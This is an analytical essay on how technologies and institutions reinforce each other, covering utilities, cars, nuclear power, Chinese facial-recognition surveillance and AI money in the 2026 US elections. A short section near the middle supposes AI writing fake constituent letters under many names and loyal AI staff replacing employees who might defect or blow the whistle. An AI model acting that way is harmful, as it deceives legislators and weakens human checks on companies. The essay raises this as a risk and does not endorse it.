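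In 1978 Congress passed an energy law with a little-noticed section that encouraged small plants, including ones that supply both electricity and heat. These plants competed well with the utilities' giant ones, which undermined the argument that electricity was a natural monopoly. Companies other than utilities owned 1.5% of American generating capacity in 1992 and 34.7% in 2003. Banks, manufacturers and universities found new opportunities with the newcomers and stopped supporting the old system. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting) has since extended Hughes's theory to cover what happens to large systems after their momentum peaks.

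### Who the street was for

A custom had to change before cars could dominate cities. In 1910 most Americans thought streets were for everybody, including children at play, and that a driver who went faster than a horse was responsible for any harm. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) describes how motoring groups changed this view. Traffic accidents probably killed more than 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, and about three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians.

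Many people wanted to slow cars down by changing the cars themselves. In 1923 in Cincinnati, 42,000 people signed petitions for a local law requiring a device that would shut off a car's engine at 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motoring clubs organised a well-funded campaign against it, and voters overwhelmingly rejected the plan. Even so, in a 1926 survey, 318 police chiefs favoured speed-limiting devices and 161 opposed them.

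The Cincinnati vote frightened the car industry into trying to change what people thought streets were for. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and motorists used "jaywalker" for pedestrians who crossed where they liked. Safety campaigns popularized the term with clowns, mock trials and Boy Scouts who handed out cards to offenders. The carmakers' trade association also gave newspapers forms for reporting accidents and sent back statistics compiled from them. Before the first completed forms arrived, George Graham, who had proposed the service, announced that pedestrians caused most accidents.

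In Los Angeles, a traffic commission dominated by motoring interests hired Miller McClintock, a doctoral student at Harvard, to write a new traffic code. The code, which became a national model, took effect in January 1925 and confined pedestrians on downtown streets to crosswalks. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while it publicised the rules. When enforcement began, police whistled at offenders and relied mainly on bystanders' laughter to shame them into complying. This also avoided court cases that judges might have decided in the pedestrians' favour.

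Some historians give the industry less credit. Scott Bottles, whom Norton cites, concluded that the public in Los Angeles chose to make driving easier because people preferred cars to crowded streetcars. The size of the defeat in Cincinnati is consistent with that view, although opponents of the device had much more money. Norton's evidence is stronger on how the rules changed than on whether cars would have won without the campaign. The new rules also affected the technology. A fast car is worth much less if people expect it to go at the speed of a horse, and cities could hardly build roads for fast traffic while people thought it did not belong on city streets.

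### Fuel tax and freeways

In 1956 Congress raised the federal fuel tax from two to three cents a gallon and created the Highway Trust Fund, which reserved the revenue for roads. The federal government paid 90% of the cost of the Interstate highways. New roads encouraged driving, and the tax on the fuel drivers bought paid for more roads.

A rough calculation suggests that this feedback was weaker than it sounds. A car that travelled 15 miles on a gallon paid 0.2 cents in federal tax for each mile. Suppose a mile of new highway cost $1 million and carried 20,000 vehicles a day. Those 7.3 million vehicle-miles a year would bring in $14,600. Even if all this traffic was new, the tax would return only about 29% of the cost in twenty years, a loop gain of about 0.3. The fund grew mostly because Americans were driving more everywhere. Politically, it mainly stopped legislators from spending the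 money on anything else, including the trains and buses that competed with cars.

Opposition grew when the highways reached crowded cities. In 1959, after large protests, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors rejected seven of the city's ten planned freeways. The vote had force because California needed the city's consent to close streets. The governor of Massachusetts halted most highway building in the Boston area in 1970, and a year later the Supreme Court ruled in favour of residents trying to keep a highway out of a Memphis park. But Interstate 94 destroyed hundreds of homes in Rondo, a largely Black neighbourhood of St Paul, Minnesota, despite residents' objections.

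In 1973 Congress let cities spend some highway money on public transport. The link between fuel tax and roads weakened further because Congress left the tax at 18.4 cents a gallon for more than thirty years after raising it in 1993, while prices rose and cars used less fuel. Since 2008 Congress has repeatedly had to top up the highway fund from other taxes.

The revolts stopped particular roads from being built, but the suburbs, shopping centres and workplaces that people had already built around driving remained. A family in such a suburb may need a car even if nobody lobbies for cars any more.

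### The submarine reactor on land

Military needs shaped nuclear power before it had a commercial market. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The US Navy developed this "light-water" design for submarines, which needed a compact engine. When the government wanted a civilian power station, it gave the job to the same naval team. The team's reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, first supplied the grid in December 1957, according to the Naval Submarine League.

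Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, explains the success of the light-water reactor through increasing returns. Engineers learned from each reactor how to build the next one more cheaply and reliably, so the Navy's early work gave light water a lead. By the time other designs were ready, utilities were already familiar with it. General Electric and Westinghouse increased the lead in the 1960s by selling about a dozen light-water plants at fixed prices, at a loss. Cowan writes that experts considered light water inferior to other designs, and *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) argues that it kept out safer and cheaper alternatives.

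It is hard to be sure that gas-cooled reactors would have been cheaper than light-water reactors. Gas-cooled reactors once looked likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and Britain kept building them. Its second generation suffered long delays and high costs, and Britain chose light water for its next plant. Gas cooling might have done better with as much early development as light water received, but nobody can test that now.

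Congress also changed the law so that the nuclear power industry could exist. Companies would not build reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only $60 million. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. A government study that year had estimated that the worst accident might cause $7 billion of property damage, more than twelve times the limit. The Act therefore moved part of the risk from the industry to taxpayers and possible victims. Congress has renewed it several times, most recently in 2024.

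The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, so an official who demanded a costly safety feature could make the agency's own programme less successful. As criticism of this conflict grew, Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The nuclear boom was already ending. Utilities had ordered reactors assuming that electricity demand would keep growing at about 7% a year, which would almost double it in ten years. Hirsh and Sovacool put actual growth after 1973 at about 2.4% a year, which adds only 27% in ten years. High interest rates made slow construction projects much more expensive, and new safety requirements added to the cost. Utilities eventually cancelled more than a hundred reactors, including all those they had ordered after 1973. The collapse had begun before the 1979 accident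 at Three Mile Island, which deepened it.

Nuclear power shows that an industry can shrink while one of its early technical choices, in this case the light-water reactor design, remains locked in.

### How long the loops lasted

The dates below are rough, because a loop has no official beginning or end.

| Technology | What kept the loop going | Approximate period | What weakened it | What remained |
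|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Land grants and the political power of large companies | 1850 to 1906 | Stronger regulation, then competition from roads | Federal regulation, until 1980 |
| Electric power | Protected monopolies and ever larger plants | 1907 to 1978 | Machines that stopped improving, expensive fuel and new competitors | State commissions and the grid |
| Cars | Rules that favoured drivers, then money reserved for roads | 1920s to 1973 | Local protests, then a tax that lost its value | Cities built around driving |
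| Nuclear power | Naval research, limited liability and a friendly regulator | 1954 to 1974 | Slow growth in demand and rising costs | The light-water design |

The nuclear loop was the shortest-lived, probably because it depended on a few dozen large customers who could all stop ordering within a couple of years. Electricity and cars had millions of satisfied users, many of whom had arranged their homes and jobs around these technologies. Four cases can't establish a rule, but a loop plausibly lasts longer when more people benefit from it.

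Laws aimed directly at an industry had mixed results. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 broke up the holding companies without slowing the growth of electricity, while the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 changed the system more than its supporters intended. High costs and rival technologies often changed an industry as much as regulators did. A crisis did not determine the policy that followed it. After the 1973 oil shock, Congress could have given utilities more protection, but it opened the market to their competitors instead.

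### The technologies that lost

These four cases are a biased sample. People write histories of railways and cars because they transformed the country, so anyone who studies only such technologies will find that reinforcing loops are powerful. If a hundred technologies won government support and only ten became famous, a historian who looked only at those ten would conclude that support always leads to success, when it did so one time in ten.

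Some of the less famous technologies failed even with strong institutions behind them. The US government spent years and about $1 billion on a supersonic airliner before Congress ended the funding in 1971. In 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to turn coal and shale into oil, with billions of dollars to spend, but the price of oil fell and Congress abolished it within six years. Neither technology produced enough revenue or loyal users to protect the programme that supported it.

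English councils had a stronger position than Chicago's, because an 1882 law let local authorities buy out an electricity company after 21 years. Investors stayed away, and Parliament extended the period to 42 years in 1888. The same technology thus grew at different speeds under different institutions. This supports the view that technologies are social products open to democratic control, which Smith (1994) attributes to most historians in *Does Technology Drive History?*. But England did electrify, so the councils affected the timing and ownership of electrification more than whether it happened.

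### A technology that can do the thinking

The most serious objection to all these comparisons is that no locomotive, turbine, car or reactor could do the work of its own engineers, lobbyists or regulators. Insull needed a publicity staff, the car industry needed McClintock to write its traffic code, and the utilities needed lawyers who could argue better than the commissions. AI can already do some of this work and may eventually do most of it.

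The difference could matter most in engineering. The electricity industry lost its momentum partly because its engineers could no longer make better steam plants. AI that helps to develop its successors might get past a similar obstacle, but it would still need chips, buildings and power. Because of those needs, people could still resist it in the way that stopped San Francisco's freeways. A town can refuse permission for a data centre without understanding the software inside it, but developers can often build in another town, an option that planners of a freeway through San Francisco didn't have.

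AI could strengthen both lobbyists and regulators. The lobbyists of 1935 sent Congress messages under other people's names, and AI would make it easy to write a different letter for every name. An investigator could still ask the supposed senders whether they had written. Regulators with small budgets could also use AI to check a company's figures, which the early utility commissions seldom had the staff to do. But a commission that relied on a system from the company it regulated would be in the same position as the newspapers that let carmakers compile their accident statistics.

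These loops can also break when people leave them, and replacing people with AI could make this less likely. The old electricity system weakened when bankers, manufacturers and universities found better opportunities elsewhere. Similarly, an engineer who doubts a reactor's safety can resign and tell a newspaper. A company staffed largely by loyal AI systems would face fewer such defections. AI systems that refused harmful instructions might replace some of this protection, but the company would strongly influence what they refused.

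The lessons about money and legal design depend less on who does the thinking. A tax reserved for one purpose, a limit on liability or an agency with two conflicting jobs would have much the same effect on AI as on roads or reactors. An AI industry might also want regulation that keeps out competitors, as Insull did. Its support for a rule would therefore be poor evidence either that the rule was useless or that it was good for the public.

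The length of these loops is the weakest guide to the future. They lasted roughly 20 to 70 years, so voters had between 10 and 35 congressional elections in which to respond. If AI went through a comparable cycle in five years, voters would have two or three elections, and the cycle would be shorter than the investigation of the holding companies alone, which took seven years.

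## Facial recognition and political control in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used data from China to test whether facial recognition helps the government control unrest, and whether the government's purchases help companies develop more AI. Together, these two effects would form a feedback loop.

To measure unrest, they used records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. To track purchases, they searched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for deals with 7,837 facial recognition companies. Police and other public security agencies signed 28,023 of these deals. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. To measure innovation, they counted the new software and major upgrades that Chinese companies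 must register with a ministry, and looked for announcements of export deals.

### From unrest to police purchases

Police bought more facial recognition technology in the quarter after local unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) rose by about 18 episodes (one standard deviation), police bought about 0.7 more contracts (0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

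Something else, such as a change in the local economy, might still have caused both the unrest and the police purchases, so Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the unrest that the weather predicted. A thunderstorm may keep people off the streets, but it is unlikely to change what the police buy in any other way. An algorithm searched 18 kinds of weather data for the combinations that best predicted unrest. It also accounted for whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day, because the weather makes little difference when nobody wants to protest. The effect was larger with this method, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

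The police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs instead of patrol duties. This is a small step towards a state that needs fewer human supporters, although it still needs officers for desk work.

### Whether the purchases reduce unrest

Police buy the most AI where they expect unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less AI could make it look as if AI caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead looked at what happened in weather that usually favours unrest. If AI helps the police, such weather should lead to less unrest in places where they have already bought a lot of AI than in places where they have bought little.

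The table shows how much the effect of favourable weather shrank when a local government's past purchases were one standard deviation higher.

| What the government had bought | Reduction in the weather's effect |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition for public security agencies | 25% |
| Facial recognition and cameras for public security agencies | 62% |
| Facial recognition for other agencies | 5%, which could be chance |

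The bottom row is a placebo test. AI for hospitals, schools and public banks did not appear to reduce unrest. It should have if local governments that buy a lot of AI have less unrest because they are better run or keener on new technology. Past unrest did not change the weather's effect on unrest, so a general crackdown after earlier protests is also an unlikely explanation.

The 25% figure is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost zero to about 50%. Unlike the weather, the AI purchases were not close to random, and police chiefs who bought a lot of AI may also have taken other measures that aren't in the data.

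*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, reaches a similar result with different data. It uses 8.2 million street-view images to locate cameras and compares their locations with data on 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras alone made no reliable difference to a city's total. In the most heavily watched places, they reduced protests within 200 metres and may have pushed some a little further away. The paper covers almost fifteen times as many events, but it is weaker evidence of causation because the link between facial recognition and protests is only a correlation across cities.

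### From police contracts to new software

Beraja and colleagues also tested whether politically motivated contracts led companies to produce more software. They counted a contract as politically motivated if a public security agency signed it in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Within two years of its first such contract, a company had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of these were for commercial customers, three or four were for the government, and the rest had no clear customer. Before winning these contracts, the companies had not been producing more software than others.

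Police contracts bring in money and can give a company access to data that it could hardly collect itself, such as video from street cameras. The company can use what it learns from that video to develop a product for shops.

Any government contract might help a company by giving it income or political connections. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared companies with police contracts to companies whose first contract came from another kind of agency, such as a public hospital, in places with similarly high unrest. Those with police contracts produced 9.8 more products over two years. This gap fell to 4.0, and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, after adjusting for company size and contract value. It was about the same size but clearer when they used unrest predicted from the weather. They argue that the adjustment goes too far, because money is one of the ways a contract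 helps. That is reasonable, but without the adjustment, some of the gap may come from larger contracts rather than from anything special about working for the police.

A politically motivated contract also roughly tripled a company's likelihood of starting to export. But only 1% of the companies with such contracts exported between 2014 and 2021, so this result depends on very few companies.

The companies with contracts do not seem to have grown at the expense of other facial recognition companies. Beraja and colleagues could not tell whether police demand drew money and engineers away from other kinds of AI.

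### How complete the loop is

Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI innovation and China's autocratic government reinforce each other. They add that China's stability does not yet depend mainly on AI, and that its AI industry does not depend mainly on repression.

Their estimates can't be combined into a loop gain because they show that contracts lead to more software, but not how much that software improves the next system the police buy. Part of the loop is also balancing, since the police have less reason to buy facial recognition if it reduces unrest. Purchases would then keep growing only if officials had other motives, such as fear of future protests. A few years of data also cannot show whether a regime could make its hold on power permanent.

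The data also have weaknesses. Protests made up only about a quarter of the unrest in an average prefecture, and the rest was demands and threats. Beraja and colleagues identified contracts partly by supplier, and some suppliers also make hardware, so some contracts may have been for ordinary equipment.

The unrest data come from news reports, so censorship could make AI look more effective than it is. If the police forces that bought the most AI were also the best at suppressing news, their cities would seem calmer than they were. Beraja and colleagues reply that the authorities did not generally censor local unrest at the time, and that they got similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in sensitivity. Their counts of unrest also closely matched figures from Radio Free Asia.

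That defence would be much weaker today. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2026) counted 846 acts of dissent in the second quarter of 2026, 45% fewer than a year earlier, but attributes much of the fall to a censorship campaign that began in February. It estimates that protest-related posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by half.

### The protests of late 2022

In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities protested against the government's strict Covid rules, and some called for greater political freedom. AFP's *China police deploy high-tech tools to crush protests* (2022) described the scale as "unseen in decades". China already had millions of surveillance cameras, but they evidently did not prevent people from gathering.

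The technology was more useful to the police after the protests. *How China's police used phones and faces to track protesters*, a New York Times report in Deccan Herald, describes a young man, Zhang, who went to a protest in Beijing in a balaclava and goggles, and changed his jacket when he thought officers were following him. The police called him the next day because they had detected his phone near the protest, and 20 minutes later three officers were at his door. Another protester, Wang, had taken off his mask. The police told him that facial recognition had identified him and that he would get "no second chance". Zhang expected such visits to make it very difficult to mobilise people again.

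The police also responded to protest as they had in the earlier data. According to the AI Incident Database's summary of a Washington Post investigation, Shanghai's Xuhui district bought a 620-camera surveillance system covering a street where people had protested the month before. Companies have developed products for this market, and Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* describes one from the camera maker Dahua.

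But the government also gave the protesters much of what they wanted by abandoning its Covid policy. Global Voices cites officials and advisers who said the protests had alarmed President Xi Jinping and his inner circle, and argues that the protests sped up the policy change. Others, including the exiled artist Ai Weiwei, thought the protests had little effect on the regime. Because the government made concessions and tracked down protesters at about the same time, it is hard to tell which did more to end the protests.

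These events are only a partial counterexample, because an effect of 25% would still allow for many protests, especially when people across the country share a grievance. But the events do count against the idea that surveillance had made the government immune to public pressure.

China had 48% more protests in the first 11 months of 2025 than in the same period a year earlier, according to a Sky News analysis reported by Tibetan Review. Most recent protests are about everyday matters such as unpaid wages and property management, and a weak economy explains much of the increase. Repression can also draw more people into a protest. In June 2026 residents of Chongqing protested over a man who had abused and killed cats and dogs. Freedom House reports that more people joined when the police detained some of the protesters on the first day. The police ended the protest with a crackdown three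 days later.

### Exporting surveillance

The same economists studied whether AI developed partly for China's police strengthens governments elsewhere. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

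China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after accounting for its trade in other advanced technologies. American exports showed no such pattern. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest raised the likelihood by 7 to 10 percentage points. Mature democracies did not respond to unrest this way, so the first half of the Chinese loop does not seem to operate in them, at least through imports from China.

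Autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also had declines in election quality. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the imports caused this. A government that wants more control may buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time. Imports of American surveillance AI were associated with a similar, though less certain, decline.

They also found that, of these 44 countries, only one of the 21 that had imported the most during unrest later became an established democracy, compared with five of the other 23. This is suggestive, but if the six transitions had occurred at random among the 44 countries, the heavy importers would have had one or none about 11% of the time.

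Autocracies that import surveillance equipment may not get the same results as China. *The Sentinel State* (2024), an interview in The Diplomat about a book on Chinese surveillance, argues that the equipment does improve their surveillance, but that China's system is formidable because the Communist Party combines technology with its own extensive organisation.

### Newer AI

Chinese institutions are now applying language models to the same work. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) reports that since early 2025 several have been developing AI that draws on reports from "grid workers", local staff who monitor a neighbourhood and upload incidents through an app. *O estado de vigilância impulsionado por IA da China* (2026), the Portuguese version of an article in the Journal of Democracy, reports that language models are also starting to direct police officers,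 which officers in command centres used to do themselves using data filtered by AI. These accounts show that the police want the new systems, but not that the systems reduce unrest or that police orders help the systems' developers.

Any system that predicts who will cause trouble will flag some harmless people and miss some troublemakers, and *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that rulers can reduce one kind of mistake only by accepting more of the other. Suppose the police in a city of 10 million want to find 1,000 protest organisers. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else would produce 900 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones. A stricter setting might cut the false alerts to 1,000 but miss half of the organisers. Acting on false alerts angers people who had no plans to protest, while missed organisers are free to continue.

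Repression may also spoil the data that AI needs, because people who fear punishment hide their opinions, leaving fewer examples of dissent for AI to learn from. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. In an experiment with Chinese censorship data, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang found that AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression. Accuracy fell most in crises, when people said what they really thought. More data did not easily solve the problem, although material from freer countries helped. Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that Chinese users keep inventing puns and euphemisms to get past the censors.

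This is balancing feedback, because more control makes the tools of control less effective. It probably affects language models much more than facial recognition, since frightened people change what they write but can't easily change their faces.

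## Industry money, voters and AI law in the United States

In the United States, elected legislators write the laws on AI, whereas Chinese police can buy AI without voters' approval. If AI wealth led to looser rules in the United States, and looser rules led to more AI wealth, this would probably have to happen through election campaigns. Donors with AI money spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections, but they were on both sides of the debate over regulation.

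### The cryptocurrency model

The AI industry's political groups copied Fairshake, a super PAC that gets most of its money from the cryptocurrency companies Coinbase and Ripple and from Andreessen Horowitz. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake built up a huge fund, punished candidates who wanted strict rules, and supported friendly ones in both parties. Its main target in 2024 was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. The crypto industry spent $40 million supporting his opponent, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* (2026), and Brown lost by just under 4 points. Fairshake immediately took credit, but Brown might have lost anyway. He did much better than his party's presidential candidate, who lost Ohio to Donald Trump by 11 points on the same day.

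In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a constant value in dollars. The industry wanted the law because it gave these tokens a clear legal status. Eighteen Democratic senators voted for it, and some may have been thinking of Brown. But Republicans had also won both chambers, and the new president had promised to help the industry. Truthout's *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington* reports that Trump's family has made at least $2.3 billion from cryptocurrency in his second term. Fairshake's spending may have helped pass the law, but nobody has separated its effect from these other causes.

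The crypto industry has done worse since then. In September 2026, the CLARITY Act, a broader bill that the industry badly wanted, failed to advance in the Senate by 49 votes to 50. Brown then ran for Ohio's other Senate seat. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million to stop him, 60% more than in 2024, but he won by about 4 points. The shift in votes between the parties explains the two Ohio results better than the spending does.

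### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, the super PAC that tried to influence New York's RAISE Act, began work in August 2025. It wants a single set of light national rules that would override state laws. Stan (2026) explains in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the industry argues fifty different sets of rules would slow development and help China. Like Fairshake, the PAC supports both parties, through a Democratic arm called Think Big and a Republican one called American Mission. It also borrowed Fairshake's approach to advertising. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that its advertisements discuss subjects such as immigration and the economy, and may not mention AI.

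Almost all of the main committee's money came from four people. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each.

Public First, led by two former members of Congress, wants stronger safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless adequate federal ones replace them. It consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and several super PACs. The nonprofit has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News (2026). Anthropic stipulated that its money must not go to elections. This restriction probably matters less than it seems to, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for public education and spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to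 its Democratic super PAC in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also personally gave $1 million to one of the super PACs.

### Reconciling the totals

Published figures for Leading the Future differ by tens of millions of dollars, mainly because they count different things.

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $140 million | Money announced for the whole network, including promises |
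| $125.8 million | Contributions to the main committee, according to one reading of its filings |
| $76 million | The main committee's income up to 14 October 2026 |
| $52.2 million | The main committee's payments up to the same date |
| At least $54 million | The whole network's election spending |

The $125.8 million figure comes from Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026), and the $76 million figure comes from Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). The difference is almost exactly $50 million. Truthdig lists $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and another $25 million from each of the firm's two founders, so it has probably counted the same $50 million twice.

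The largest figure includes money that was never given. Fox News' *AI power players pour cash into competitive primaries* (2026) describes an earlier total of $125 million as "commitments" to the group and associated organisations. Brockman later cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million.

Payments are also easy to count twice. Of the main committee's $52.2 million, $47 million went to other committees. If it gives American Mission $10 million and American Mission spends that on advertisements, adding the two committees' payments gives $20 million, although only $10 million was spent on advertising.

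*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives higher figures of at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First, by that group's own count. Some of this money did not go to congressional races. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida, and an affiliate spent more than $5 million on television advertisements that praised data centres in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas without endorsing a candidate. The $79 million is therefore the better measure of the groups' spending on congressional races.

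Rich technology investors spent large sums on politics. Elon Musk alone put more than $445 million into the elections. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

### The fight over Alex Bores

The most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June 2026, in which Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million in his favour. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts the support at $19 million, apparently because he counts other groups that favour regulation. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million.

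Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wants a moratorium on new data centres, so his win was hardly a victory for light regulation. In his victory speech, he promised not to take his cues from either AI company. Lasher had been the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million into supporting him. The district was likely to elect a supporter of AI regulation whatever the super PACs did.

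The attacks may even have helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is an ally of Bores, and the $15 million from Public First must have helped too. The race also caused trouble for the attacks' funders. Many OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman withdrew his second gift. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

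### The results in November

Both networks then mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future's largest exception was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million to support the Republican senator Darline Graham. (Some reports give about $2 million, which covers American Mission alone.) Graham still lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", although Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

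Of Leading the Future's 48 candidates, 41 won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, including Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, the architects of major AI laws in Colorado and California. Both will now sit in the House of Representatives.

On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted for restrictions, so the two totals must cover slightly different sets of votes. Neither set is a fair sample of the country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where opponents are numerous and well organised. Still, these votes affect AI's development more directly than the election of one new member of Congress, since they limit where companies can build.

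### Why win rates are misleading

A group can have a high win rate without affecting any election. Suppose it supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 50% chance. If its money makes no difference, it should expect 38 wins among the favourites and 4 among the others, or 42 out of 48. Leading the Future's record was about the same. The probabilities here are invented, but most of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats.

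Fairshake claimed a win rate of about 92% in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to support candidates who lost.

A low win rate is equally hard to interpret. Public First may have done worse than its rival because it chose harder races, where money had more chance of making a difference. Win rates also depended on the national swing. Democrats took both chambers, so groups that had supported Republicans in close races mostly lost, however well they spent their money. By the morning after the election, crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a declared winner, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Some of the candidates they supported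 might have lost by more without the help.

The effect of campaign spending is best judged against what would have happened without it. If spending raised a favored candidate's chances of winning from 50% to 55% in each of eight close races, it would add an average of 0.4 seats to that side's total, too small a difference to detect in a single election.

Super PACs may also spend money on a race more to influence other politicians than to decide the race itself. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes the argument, made before the Bores vote, that Bores would have little effect on AI law as one junior member of Congress, but that other candidates might hesitate to support strict rules if they saw what happened to him. If this deterrence works, vote counts won't show it, because nobody will introduce the bills.

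The visible evidence that industry money deters legislators from regulating AI is weak. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia kept pursuing AI regulation after the White House pressed him to drop a bill, and he won his state senate race after criticising AI super PACs in his campaign. In Florida, Byron Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulations even though the donors who helped him opposed them. But legislators who stay quiet out of fear are unlikely to tell reporters about it, so this kind of evidence understates deterrence. Leading the Future finished the campaign with about $20 million, which it can use to threaten candidates in 2028.

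Some of the reaction opposed the industry's influence, as balancing feedback would. Technology workers and activists started a new super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, to oppose the industry's money. In November the Democratic National Committee presented a rule that would require candidates to denounce certain advertisements from outside groups if they want to take part in its debates before the 2028 presidential primaries. The rule might make such advertisements less welcome to candidates, but it can't stop anyone from buying them.

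### What political scientists have found about money

Candidates who spend more tend to win more often, but donors also prefer to give to likely winners, so it is hard to tell how much the spending helps. In *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (1994), the economist Steven Levitt compared elections in which the same two candidates faced each other, which removes most of the effect of differences in their talent and appeal. He found that an extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote.

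Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that advertising and contact from campaigns had no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. Persuasion seemed to work better in primaries, where voters can't simply choose their usual party, and the AI networks spent most of their money there.

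*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, reviewed about 40 studies of how campaign contributions affect votes in Congress. In three-quarters of cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to work against the donors. Donors do seem to get more attention, however. In an experiment by Kalla and Broockman, published in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told a random selection of them that the people attending were donors. Senior officials in those offices were three to four times as likely to make themselves available.

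Most of this research concerns ordinary donations to candidates, which the law limits to a few thousand dollars each. A committee that can spend $8 million against one person is a different kind of threat, and these studies provide little evidence about it. The finding about access may be the most relevant to AI. Few legislators know much about the technology, so those who meet an AI company's staff may rely on them for explanations as well as money.

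### AI law in December 2026

Despite its political spending, the AI industry has not yet won the national law it wanted. By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither general rules for frontier AI nor a law overriding state rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal state laws by executive order.

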